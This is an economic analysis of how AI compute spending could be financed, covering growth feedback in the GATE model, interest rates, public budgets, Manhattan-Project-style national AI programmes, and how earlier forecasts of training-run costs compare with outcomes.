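*growth in AI spending = AI's share of output × extra yearly output per dollar invested*

The loop from AI investment to higher output and back to AI spending is much stronger in an economy that already devotes a large share of its output to AI. Suppose AI investment takes 2.5% of output and each dollar invested adds 30 cents to yearly output. The loop then raises AI spending by only 0.75% a year. For the loop alone to produce 20% growth, each dollar would have to add $8 to yearly output. GATE's planner invests 24% of world output in AI, and at that share each dollar would have to add only 83 cents.

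Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE's default simulation, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of the tasks in the economy. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. When they included the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty described earlier, and assumed that displaced workers never move to other tasks, growth was 12% a year with AI able to do 40% of tasks. The 12% and 20% figures come from different model settings, so comparing them doesn't show how growth changes as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

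It may seem odd that automating under a third of tasks could have such a large effect, since people would still have to do the rest. A standard formula for labour that consists of many complementary tasks helps to explain it. If AI workers are unlimited and displaced people move to the remaining tasks, effective labour can rise by at most a factor of

*(1 − a)^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)*

where *a* is the share of tasks automated and *ρ* measures how easily one task can replace another. With GATE's default *ρ* of −0.65 and 30% of tasks automated, the limit is about 2.5. (It is 1.7 if nobody moves.) A 2.5-fold rise spread over five years is 20% a year, although the economy would also need more machines and buildings to match. The growth would then fade unless AI learned to do more tasks.

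Potlogea and Ho call their model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model leaves out robots, innovation outside AI, and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Adoption delays would slow growth.

### What the data-centre boom has added so far

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres raised US GDP by about 0.3% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The figure is about 0.6% if it includes the extra household spending from the rise in share prices that came with the boom. These are increases in the level of GDP over the whole period, whereas GATE's 12% and 20% are growth rates for a single year.

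The estimate comes from a model that the Federal Reserve uses. Furman compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter, this spending was about 2.5% of GDP, which was 1.3 percentage points above the trend. But imports made up roughly three-quarters of the excess, and money that Americans spend on foreign chips adds nothing to US production, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP.

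An earlier calculation by Furman suggested a much larger effect. It found that without data centres and information-processing technology, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation removed this spending from the accounts. The 2026 simulation also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that hold back other investment, so it is a better guide to what the boom has caused. Its estimate may be somewhat low, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses.

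Furman's estimate is compatible with GATE because it measures the effect of building data centres and excludes any productivity gain from using AI, while GATE is mostly about the work AI does once the data centres are running. Evidence on productivity is limited so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small, based on analysis mostly finished in June. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. These figures are weak evidence about 2028, because models have improved a good deal since then and businesses usually take years to reorganise around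 a new technology.

For now, economic growth from AI does very little to increase AI spending in the United States. If GDP were 0.3% higher, a spending ceiling of 1% of GDP would rise by about $1 billion, and spending would reach it roughly a day later. Compute spending has grown by taking a larger share of GDP, possibly at the expense of other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

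### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Growth could also make compute harder to finance. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people feel that way, borrowers outnumber lenders until interest rates rise. The Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, puts this as

*r = ρ + g ÷ σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ρ* now stands for impatience, meaning how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. The parameter *σ* measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change.

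*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1. Growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to recent levels in rich countries, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

A fixed profit of $100 billion in ten years is worth $82 billion today at an interest rate of 2%, but only $7 billion at 31%. But an AI company's profits might grow with the economy. After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be nearly 14 times larger, and a profit that had grown in proportion would be worth about $93 billion today, about the same as in the slow-growing economy. The growth in profits offsets the higher interest rate because *σ* is 1. If *σ* were 0.5, interest rates would reach 61% and the same profit would be worth only $12 billion today.

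Interest rates can rise as soon as investors expect faster growth, perhaps years before that growth increases anyone's revenue, so a lab may have to pay more interest before it earns more. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion and is financed entirely with debt, an interest rate five percentage points higher adds $1.9 billion a year, about twice the site's annual operating cost.

Real interest rates tend to rise with expected economic growth, but the evidence is noisy. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year interest rates with professional forecasts of growth, using inflation-linked bonds and survey data that covered up to 89 countries. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a 0.53-point rise in the real interest rate. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes, so other factors clearly matter more in normal times. Taken at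 face value, the estimate implies that a jump in expected growth from 3% to 20% would raise rates by nine points, but nobody has observed a change of that size.

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the same logic to test whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so they concluded that either such AI was decades away or financial markets were badly wrong. Fear of a catastrophe wouldn't explain the low rates, because people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save.

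### Do interest rates have to rise?

Critics dispute both the link from growth to interest rates and the claim that investors would act on their beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on rates is less clear than the theory suggests. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, they may still value extra money highly when they are richer, and so keep saving. Uncertainty about growth also encourages saving. With *σ* = 1, growth that typically varies by 20 percentage points around its average lowers the interest rate by about two points.

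An investor who thinks the market is wrong may also have little to gain from correcting it. A bet on higher interest rates pays off either when AI has made everyone rich, so the winnings matter least, or when nobody is alive to collect them. Spending more now makes more sense for such an investor, but one person's spending hardly affects interest rates.

The most damaging reply is that most of the new wealth may go to people who own risky assets such as AI companies. Everyone else would expect to consume less and want safe savings, which would push safe interest rates down. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe debt falls to almost zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If the model is right, fast growth would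 let governments borrow cheaply, but AI companies would have to offer very high returns to sell new shares.

Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction to the one the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. Long-term US government bond yields fell around those dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

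Investors may have expected slower growth in consumption, but Andrews and Farboodi can't rule out other explanations, including Maresca's. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron argue that yields can fall without investors expecting less growth, because good news about AI could improve the government's expected finances and make its debt safer. Investment data also suggest optimism. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' spending.

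In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the long-run US real interest rate has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. AI news doesn't seem to have caused the increase, because their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the increase, and they call the rest a puzzle.

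AI companies' borrowing could raise interest rates even if growth expectations don't change, because lenders have a limited amount of money. Yields on 30-year US government bonds reached their highest level since 2007 in May 2026, and analysts partly attributed this to AI investment, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. Ed Yardeni, a strategist quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that strong demand for AI companies' bonds is drawing investors away from government debt. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the companies have begun to pay a wider premium over government bonds, which makes the two less alike and weakens the competition between them. The effect is probably real but modest, and inflation and government deficits also push yields up.

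### How growth reaches public budgets

Governments gain from growth through taxes, and many tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so their gain depends on which kinds of income grow. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that advanced AI would shift production away from labour and towards capital that companies can make more of, such as computers and robots.

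Take an invented economy that produces $100 billion, with a 25% tax on wages and a 15% tax on capital income.

| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | $21 billion |
| Income shifts to capital, no growth | $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | $18 billion |
| Income shifts to capital, output doubles | $200 billion | $60 billion | $140 billion | $36 billion |

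If AI replaces workers without raising output, government revenue falls from 21% of output to 18%. That loss is $3 billion, three times the cost of a compute programme that takes 1% of output. Output would have to grow by 17% to restore the lost revenue. If output doubled, revenue would rise from the original $21 billion to $36 billion, even at the lower share.

The government in the second row could also restore its revenue by raising the tax on capital from 15% to about 19%. But companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move, and a higher tax might discourage the investment that growth depends on. Replacing half of the lost wages with public support would cost $15 billion, far more than the lost tax revenue.

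Tax revenue can also lag behind economic growth. US tax law lets companies deduct the cost of most new equipment immediately, so a company that spends all its profit on new servers may owe little tax that year. Investors generally pay tax on rising share prices only when they sell. A fast-growing AI industry that keeps reinvesting its profits could therefore add a lot to GDP before it adds much to public budgets.

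### Debt and ageing

Spending on compute has to compete with existing commitments for any new revenue. The US government's deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, according to CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, or about 6% of GDP. Borrowing another 1% of GDP for compute would increase the deficit by about a sixth.

Interest could easily cost more than the compute. If a government owes as much as its country produces in a year, a one-point rise in interest rates eventually costs it 1% of GDP annually, once it has replaced its old debt with new. Whether it can afford this depends on growth. To keep debt steady relative to GDP, its budget before interest payments must satisfy roughly

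*surplus needed = debt × (interest rate − growth rate)*

with the surplus and the debt both measured as shares of GDP. With debt at 100% of GDP, 3% growth and a 2% interest rate, the government can run a deficit of 1% of GDP before interest. If investors come to expect an AI boom and the rate rises to 5% while growth is still 3%, it needs a surplus of 2%. If growth then reaches 20% and the rate 11%, it can run a deficit of over 7% and could easily afford a 1% compute programme. So a government might be under the most financial pressure shortly before AI makes it rich.

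Silicon Continent warns that governments of countries that adopt AI slowly might face high interest rates without the growth, because they borrow in the same world market as booming countries. The United States has long borrowed cheaply because investors pay extra for safe debt, but Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that this premium has eroded.

Ageing populations add to spending on pensions and health care whether or not AI succeeds. Growth doesn't automatically make these commitments cheaper. US Social Security, for example, ties new pensions to average wages, so pensions cost more when wages rise. If the gains from AI went mostly to capital rather than wages, pensions would take a smaller share of GDP, but voters whose wages had stagnated might want the difference spent on them rather than on data centres.

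### Which economy should set the ceiling?

A ceiling based on national GDP makes sense for a government, which can tax only its own economy. But hyperscalers sell to customers and raise money all over the world, so world output may be a better guide to how much they could eventually spend. A ceiling of 1% of world output would be about $1.1 trillion today. If world output grows 3% a year, the $1 billion run in the first example would reach the ceiling after 8.2 years, at a cost of nearly $1.4 trillion. Switching from US to world output has almost the same effect as raising US growth from 3% to 20%.

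Imports also matter less on a world scale, because the chips that add nothing to US GDP in Furman's estimate add to output in the countries that make them. Some of that income can return as investment in AI. But no single buyer controls 1% of world output, so a project of that size would need investors or governments in many countries to agree. Export controls and rivalry between states would make agreement difficult.

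For the next few years, a company's own revenue is probably a more realistic limit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If it were willing to spend up to 10% of that on one run, its ceiling would now be $6.8 billion, a small fraction of 1% of GDP. If revenue then grew by 50% a year, and the cost of a run grew 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion today, the cost would reach the company's ceiling after about four years, at $36 billion. It would take almost three more years to reach the national ceiling.

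A fast-growing company's revenue can't be the only limit on spending in a long forecast. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, the cost of a frontier training run wouldn't reach 10% of it for more than ten years, by which time a single run would cost about $10 trillion. The company would run out of customers with money to spend well before then. A forecaster can avoid this problem by calculating one ceiling from the company's revenue and another from the size of the economy for each year, then using the lower one. Revenue would usually limit spending first, and economic growth would matter mainly by raising what customers could afford.

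## How much could a government spend on a national AI project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost all mental work. This was its top recommendation. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and its cost is a common starting point for estimating what a government might spend on AI.

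### What the Manhattan and Apollo projects cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo Moon programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) calculates that each took 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo. However, the 0.8% covers everything NASA did, and Apollo received only two-thirds of NASA's money in the peak year. (The Congressional Research Service's numbers imply about 0.6% for NASA as a whole, so 0.8% may be a little high even for that.)

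| Programme in its peak year | Share of GDP | At mid-2025 GDP | At late-2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $122 billion | $134 billion |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion | $269 billion |
| Federal energy research, 1980 | 0.1% | $31 billion | $34 billion |

The last column is higher because current-dollar GDP has grown by about 10% since Berg and Ho wrote, with much of that growth coming from inflation. In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, estimated that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter (BEA 2026).

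Congress might care more about a project's share of the federal budget than its share of GDP. The Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal spending in its peak year, and Apollo took 2.2%. The US government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so the same shares would be $70 billion and $154 billion. The Pentagon has requested $46 billion for an AI Arsenal, which is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak as a share of GDP but two-thirds as a share of federal spending.

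A government can also spend far more than it planned. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the work gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check".

Spending 0.4% of 2025 GDP would come to roughly $84 billion a year for the European Union, $78 billion for China and $16 billion for the United Kingdom. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the British budget would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts of data centres a year.

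### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if it spent $244 billion a year for three years. They started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, or about $45,000 per chip.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend 80% of each year's $244 billion on hardware | $195 billion a year |
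| Buy for three years, with performance per dollar rising 30% a year | as much hardware as $779 billion buys at the starting price |
| Multiply by 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Run the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Allow for 40% utilisation | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Double the speed by using less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of NASA's, the result would be half as large.

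Berg and Ho's other estimate assumes that the government takes over hardware that companies would have bought anyway. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and added an average of $230 billion a year by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. The total would be about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that this hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the utilisation and precision in the table would give 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest run known in July 2025.

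Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 gigawatts for New York City. Earlier work by Epoch AI had found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. But Berg and Ho noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that a government could also take power from existing plants nearby. They concluded that power would be less of a bottleneck than chips.

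The power estimate is probably too low. At full load, 27 million H100s in ordinary servers would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho reduced this by assuming that newer chips are more efficient and, it seems, by counting only 40% of the load because the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed uses much more than 40% of its peak power. If it used three-quarters of its peak power, as Epoch AI assumes for the H100, the project would need about 14 gigawatts, even with the more efficient chips. The budget also suggests a higher figure, since $732 billion over three years would pay for about 19 gigawatts of data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt. The planned gas plants could not have supplied either amount.

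### What has happened since July 2025

The United States did not start such a project, but companies spent more than it would have cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably invest over $1.2 trillion in total in 2025 and 2026, though some of that is for purposes other than AI or is outside the United States.

Berg and Ho's hardware assumptions now look cautious. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total tripled in 2026 and the United States hosted 45% of it, the country would already have 27 million. Performance per dollar has also improved by about 49% a year rather than 30%, which would raise the result in the table by 18%.

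As far as anyone outside the labs knows, no training run has used as much compute as Berg and Ho's figure. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used one four-hundredth of that amount. The chips for such a run exist, but they are divided among many companies, which use them to serve customers, run experiments and train many different models.

New federal money could no longer pay for the run by the end of 2027, because it would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. To meet that deadline, a government would have to use chips owned by others.

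### How private spending compares

The four largest hyperscalers expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, or about 2.2% of US GDP. As a share of GDP, that is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak and nearly three times NASA's. Meta, the smallest of the four, expected to spend at least 0.4% of GDP. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent more in the third quarter than the whole Apollo programme cost, which was roughly $150 billion in today's money.

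These comparisons overstate US investment in AI because the totals include other kinds of investment and some foreign data centres. By Epoch AI's narrower measure, US investment was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, still well above both historical peaks.

When Berg and Ho wrote, a project with NASA's share of GDP would have cost about as much as the four hyperscalers had invested in 2024, so it could have doubled their spending. The same share of GDP now would add 37% to their 2026 total, and the Manhattan Project's share would add 18%. The hyperscalers' spending rose 84% in the year to the third quarter, and at that rate it grows 37% in about six months. Fitzgerald estimates that they will spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026, and that increase alone would match the NASA-sized budget. While chips are scarce, some of the government's money would go to higher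 prices instead of more chips.

A single project with a budget of $134 billion a year would still be much larger than any one lab. That is 2.7 times the roughly $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. At least for now, a government could therefore spend enough to control the largest AI project, but it would find it harder to greatly increase the country's total compute.

### When would public money be needed?

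*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, sets out possible futures that differ in who pays to train AI models. It describes a disagreement about whether massive investments require governments to coordinate national and global resources, or whether private companies can raise the money themselves. The answer depends on what companies expect to earn and whether they can finance the investment.

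Suppose a cluster costs $500 billion. The table shows the least a government would have to contribute in four invented cases.

| Case | Companies' expected earnings | Extra benefit to the public | Least the government must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is profitable | $600 billion | any amount | nothing |
| It is profitable, but lenders refuse | $600 billion | any amount | the cost of a loan guarantee |
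| Much of the benefit goes to others | $400 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion |
| It is a secret military system | nothing | $700 billion | $500 billion |

In the first case, a government that paid the full $500 billion would mostly be replacing money that companies were ready to spend. In the third case, a $100 billion subsidy would get the whole cluster built. Only the secret system requires a budget like the Manhattan Project's, because nobody else can buy what it produces.

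The US government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. The Congressional Research Service contrasts both with federal energy research, where the government pays for technology that is useful only if private companies want it. Spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, and most observers consider it less successful than the bomb and Moon programmes. Because AI has far more private customers than public ones, energy research is the closer comparison for most AI spending.

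Commercial AI in 2026 has mostly been in the first case, but financing is becoming harder. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a London research firm's forecast that the hyperscalers' growing data-centre commitments will leave a $600 billion gap. These companies can still borrow, so a gap doesn't mean they need government money. Public money would matter more if lenders withdrew while the companies still expected a profit.

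### What a government could do without buying chips

A government could pool existing compute. Berg and Ho estimate that putting US compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute without new money, and would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later figures for individual labs suggest a slightly smaller gain. The five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold increase would bring larger runs forward by about nine months.

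If all 6.1 million H100-equivalents had trained one model for 100 days, at Berg and Ho's utilisation and precision, they could have done about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 80 times the largest known run. Renting them for those 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $29 billion, less than the AI Arsenal. If the five developers' compute triples each year, they will have 27 million H100-equivalents by about May 2027, so a pooled run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could still finish that year.

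The $29 billion figure leaves out most of the difficulty. The labs' customers would lose service for more than three months, and the labs would want compensation for that as well as for the chips. The government could leave alone the half of the compute that serves customers, but that would halve the size of the training run. The chips are also of several designs and spread across many sites, and training one model across distant sites requires moving a lot of data between them.

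A sudden increase in scale also brings technical risks. Berg and Ho point out that the smaller test runs that normally come first take time, and that more money can't easily speed them up. A project that skipped them might spend 100 days training a model that didn't work.

The US president could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make suppliers fill government orders before other customers' orders. Berg and Ho note that the government used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating. Priority is valuable when there is a long queue for chips or power equipment, but the government still has to pay, and the companies it displaces have to wait. If the chips would otherwise have gone to a leading US lab, the country may gain little.

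Loan guarantees would cost less at first. If the government guaranteed $600 billion of borrowing and set aside 10%, the ratio the Pentagon's lending office uses, the budget would record a cost of $60 billion. That is less than half of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would equal today. But data-centre borrowers would tend to default at the same time, because they all depend on demand for AI. If a quarter of the loans defaulted and lenders recovered half of what they were owed, the government would lose $75 billion.

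### Would national security force a project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that officials will change their minds quickly once AI visibly threatens national security. The trigger might be an AI that helps beginners make biological weapons, an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He thinks officials would then find it unacceptable for start-ups to control a decisive military technology, and that only the government could protect it from foreign intelligence services.

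Aschenbrenner expects the labs to agree, under pressure, to merge their efforts with cloud companies and the government. They would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, without being owned by it. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Spending $2 trillion over three years would take about 2% of GDP a year, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

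As evidence that Congress can act on that scale, Aschenbrenner cites early 2020, when it went within weeks from ignoring COVID-19 to approving emergency spending of more than 10% of GDP. This is good evidence that a frightened government can find the money, but weaker evidence that it can quickly turn the money into compute. Much of the pandemic money went to households and businesses, which could receive it immediately, whereas chips, power plants and data centres take years to build. In an AI emergency, Congress might therefore approve the money long before a large cluster was ready.

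The Manhattan Project also suggests that a government may start slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 for early research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be similarly late and clumsy with AI.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national AI project, also raises the concern about espionage, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading US labs. It warns that such a project would be hard to set up. Even if the claim about China is true, it is a more direct argument for spending on guards, vetting and secure buildings than for a government purchase of compute.

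Critics reply that governments usually remain customers of technologies with many uses. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but they buy most of these from private industry and keep only the final military applications secret, such as the parts and design of a bomber. Buchanan and Collins, two former White House officials writing in *Foreign Affairs*, observe that private companies have developed American AI with remarkably little government direction or money, unlike earlier technological breakthroughs.

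The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to turn a finished model into a weapon. If each military use needs its own data, software and equipment, the government can protect those and let companies sell the model. If anyone who obtained the model could immediately use it to attack a country's computer systems or design weapons, protecting only those additions would be useless, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons would be more accurate. Current models are somewhere in between, and the comparison becomes more accurate as they become more capable.

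A crash programme also makes less sense if being first matters less. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States should prepare for a long contest over how widely it uses AI, instead of a sprint to a single AGI system. In July 2026 another RAND report argued that countries that lose the initial sprint could still come out ahead if they manage AI's risks better than the winners. If either report is right, a government may gain more by spending on adoption and resilience than on a larger cluster. The argument fails if the first country to build very powerful AI can use it to stop others from catching up.

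So far, the US government has mostly acted as a customer. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon changed suppliers instead of trying to take over the lab. The AI Arsenal would give the government a large amount of its own compute, but Congress hasn't funded it, and its purpose would be to run models for the military rather than to build the first AGI. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still describes the private sector as leading the frontier and looks at how commercial incentives could serve national security. Aschenbrenner's timeline allows another year or two for that to change.

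### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, reports the most careful forecast of whether such a project will happen. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met for a three-hour workshop. They assumed that someone in the United States would build an AI system by 2035 that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system.

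A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters gave 28%.

| Form of the project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
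| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a lab during the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private lab | 3% |

Participants thought the government would prefer arrangements that used private companies' staff without much coercion. Several doubted that the government would act in time if such a system arrived within a few years. Participants also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there was one.

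Before giving their final answers, the participants saw data on 35 earlier US technologies. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of the *megaprojects*, those costing more than 0.1% of GDP in a year, but only 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of important AI systems. Weighting every category equally would imply a 59% chance of a government-led project, well above the participants' estimates. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data.

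Past government megaprojects are now weaker evidence of how much a government would spend on a national AI project. One reason governments have led very expensive projects is that they could usually afford more than any company. In 2026 Amazon alone expected to invest about 0.65% of US GDP, more than six times the threshold for a megaproject. Private money has removed much of the financial reason for a government to lead an AI project, though the security reasons remain.

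Even if correct, the 34% forecast isn't the probability of a huge public budget, because the definition concerns control. One participant said that a consortium, the most likely form, might need coordination but no government money. The government could also spend $134 billion a year on its own data centres without leading the project that builds the first such system.

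## How well have forecasts of compute spending done?

Forecasters have used three methods to predict spending on AI compute. The simplest is to extend past growth. If the most expensive training run of 2022 used $40 million of compute and costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the forecast for 2025 is about $550 million. At 3.1-fold growth it is $1.2 billion, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in dollars within three years.

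A forecaster can also start from what a buyer could gain or afford. If a company worth $1 trillion can borrow 20% of its value and spends a fifth of that money on compute for one final training run, the run can cost $40 billion. This method gives a rough limit but doesn't predict when the company will reach it.

The third method adds up the chips, power and factories that suppliers can provide. If builders can complete 25 gigawatts of data centres in a year, and each gigawatt costs $38 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, companies can spend about $950 billion that year. This method works best a year or two ahead, because companies have already ordered most of the equipment. It is of little use for later years, when new factories could open or customers could cancel orders.

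### Cotra's path for the costliest training run

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the first two methods to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. According to an overview by Epoch AI, she estimated how much compute such a system would need, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend.

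Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to use $1 billion of compute, with $300 million as a more conservative figure. To reach $1 billion, spending had to double every six months from 2020, starting at about $1 million, roughly the cost of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II. Cotra thought this pace matched recent growth and that companies such as Google could afford it.

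For 2025 to 2040, Cotra asked what a company could afford if it thought it could build transformative AI. Hadshar sets out the steps in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion each. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for one project. Cotra also guessed that these companies would grow. A whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run. From this, Cotra concluded that a developer could spend about $100 billion on a final run in 2040.

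Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. (Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the value in the model itself.)

Finally, Cotra capped the cost of a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6% over its four most expensive years. Cotra assumed GDP would grow 3% a year, close to the US average of recent decades. Given US GDP of $23.3 trillion in 2021, if the cost of a run doubles every two years, it reaches the cap in about 2042, at $440 billion. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches the cap about five years later.

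### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered it.

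Their median for 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar found that this and their median for 2050 implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. The table compares this path with Cotra's, which uses the two-year doubling time.

| Year | Cotra's path | Tournament median path |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $38 million |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $57 million |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $87 million |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $131 million |
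| 2050 | $549 billion (at the cap) | $299 million |

The most aggressive forecast path uses spending levels that the typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance of being too low. It starts at about $70 million and takes more than six years to double. At the low end, some participants argued that spending would be no more than $200 million even in 2050.

### How close were they?

Both forecasts concern the compute for a single run, so the right comparison is with the amortised or rental cost of a final run. Using a different definition of cost can reverse the conclusion. For example, the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, and using that figure might suggest that Cotra's $1 billion forecast had nearly come true three years early.

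For 2025, the best comparison is Grok 4, at about $490 million, and for 2024 it is GPT-4.5, at about $390 million.

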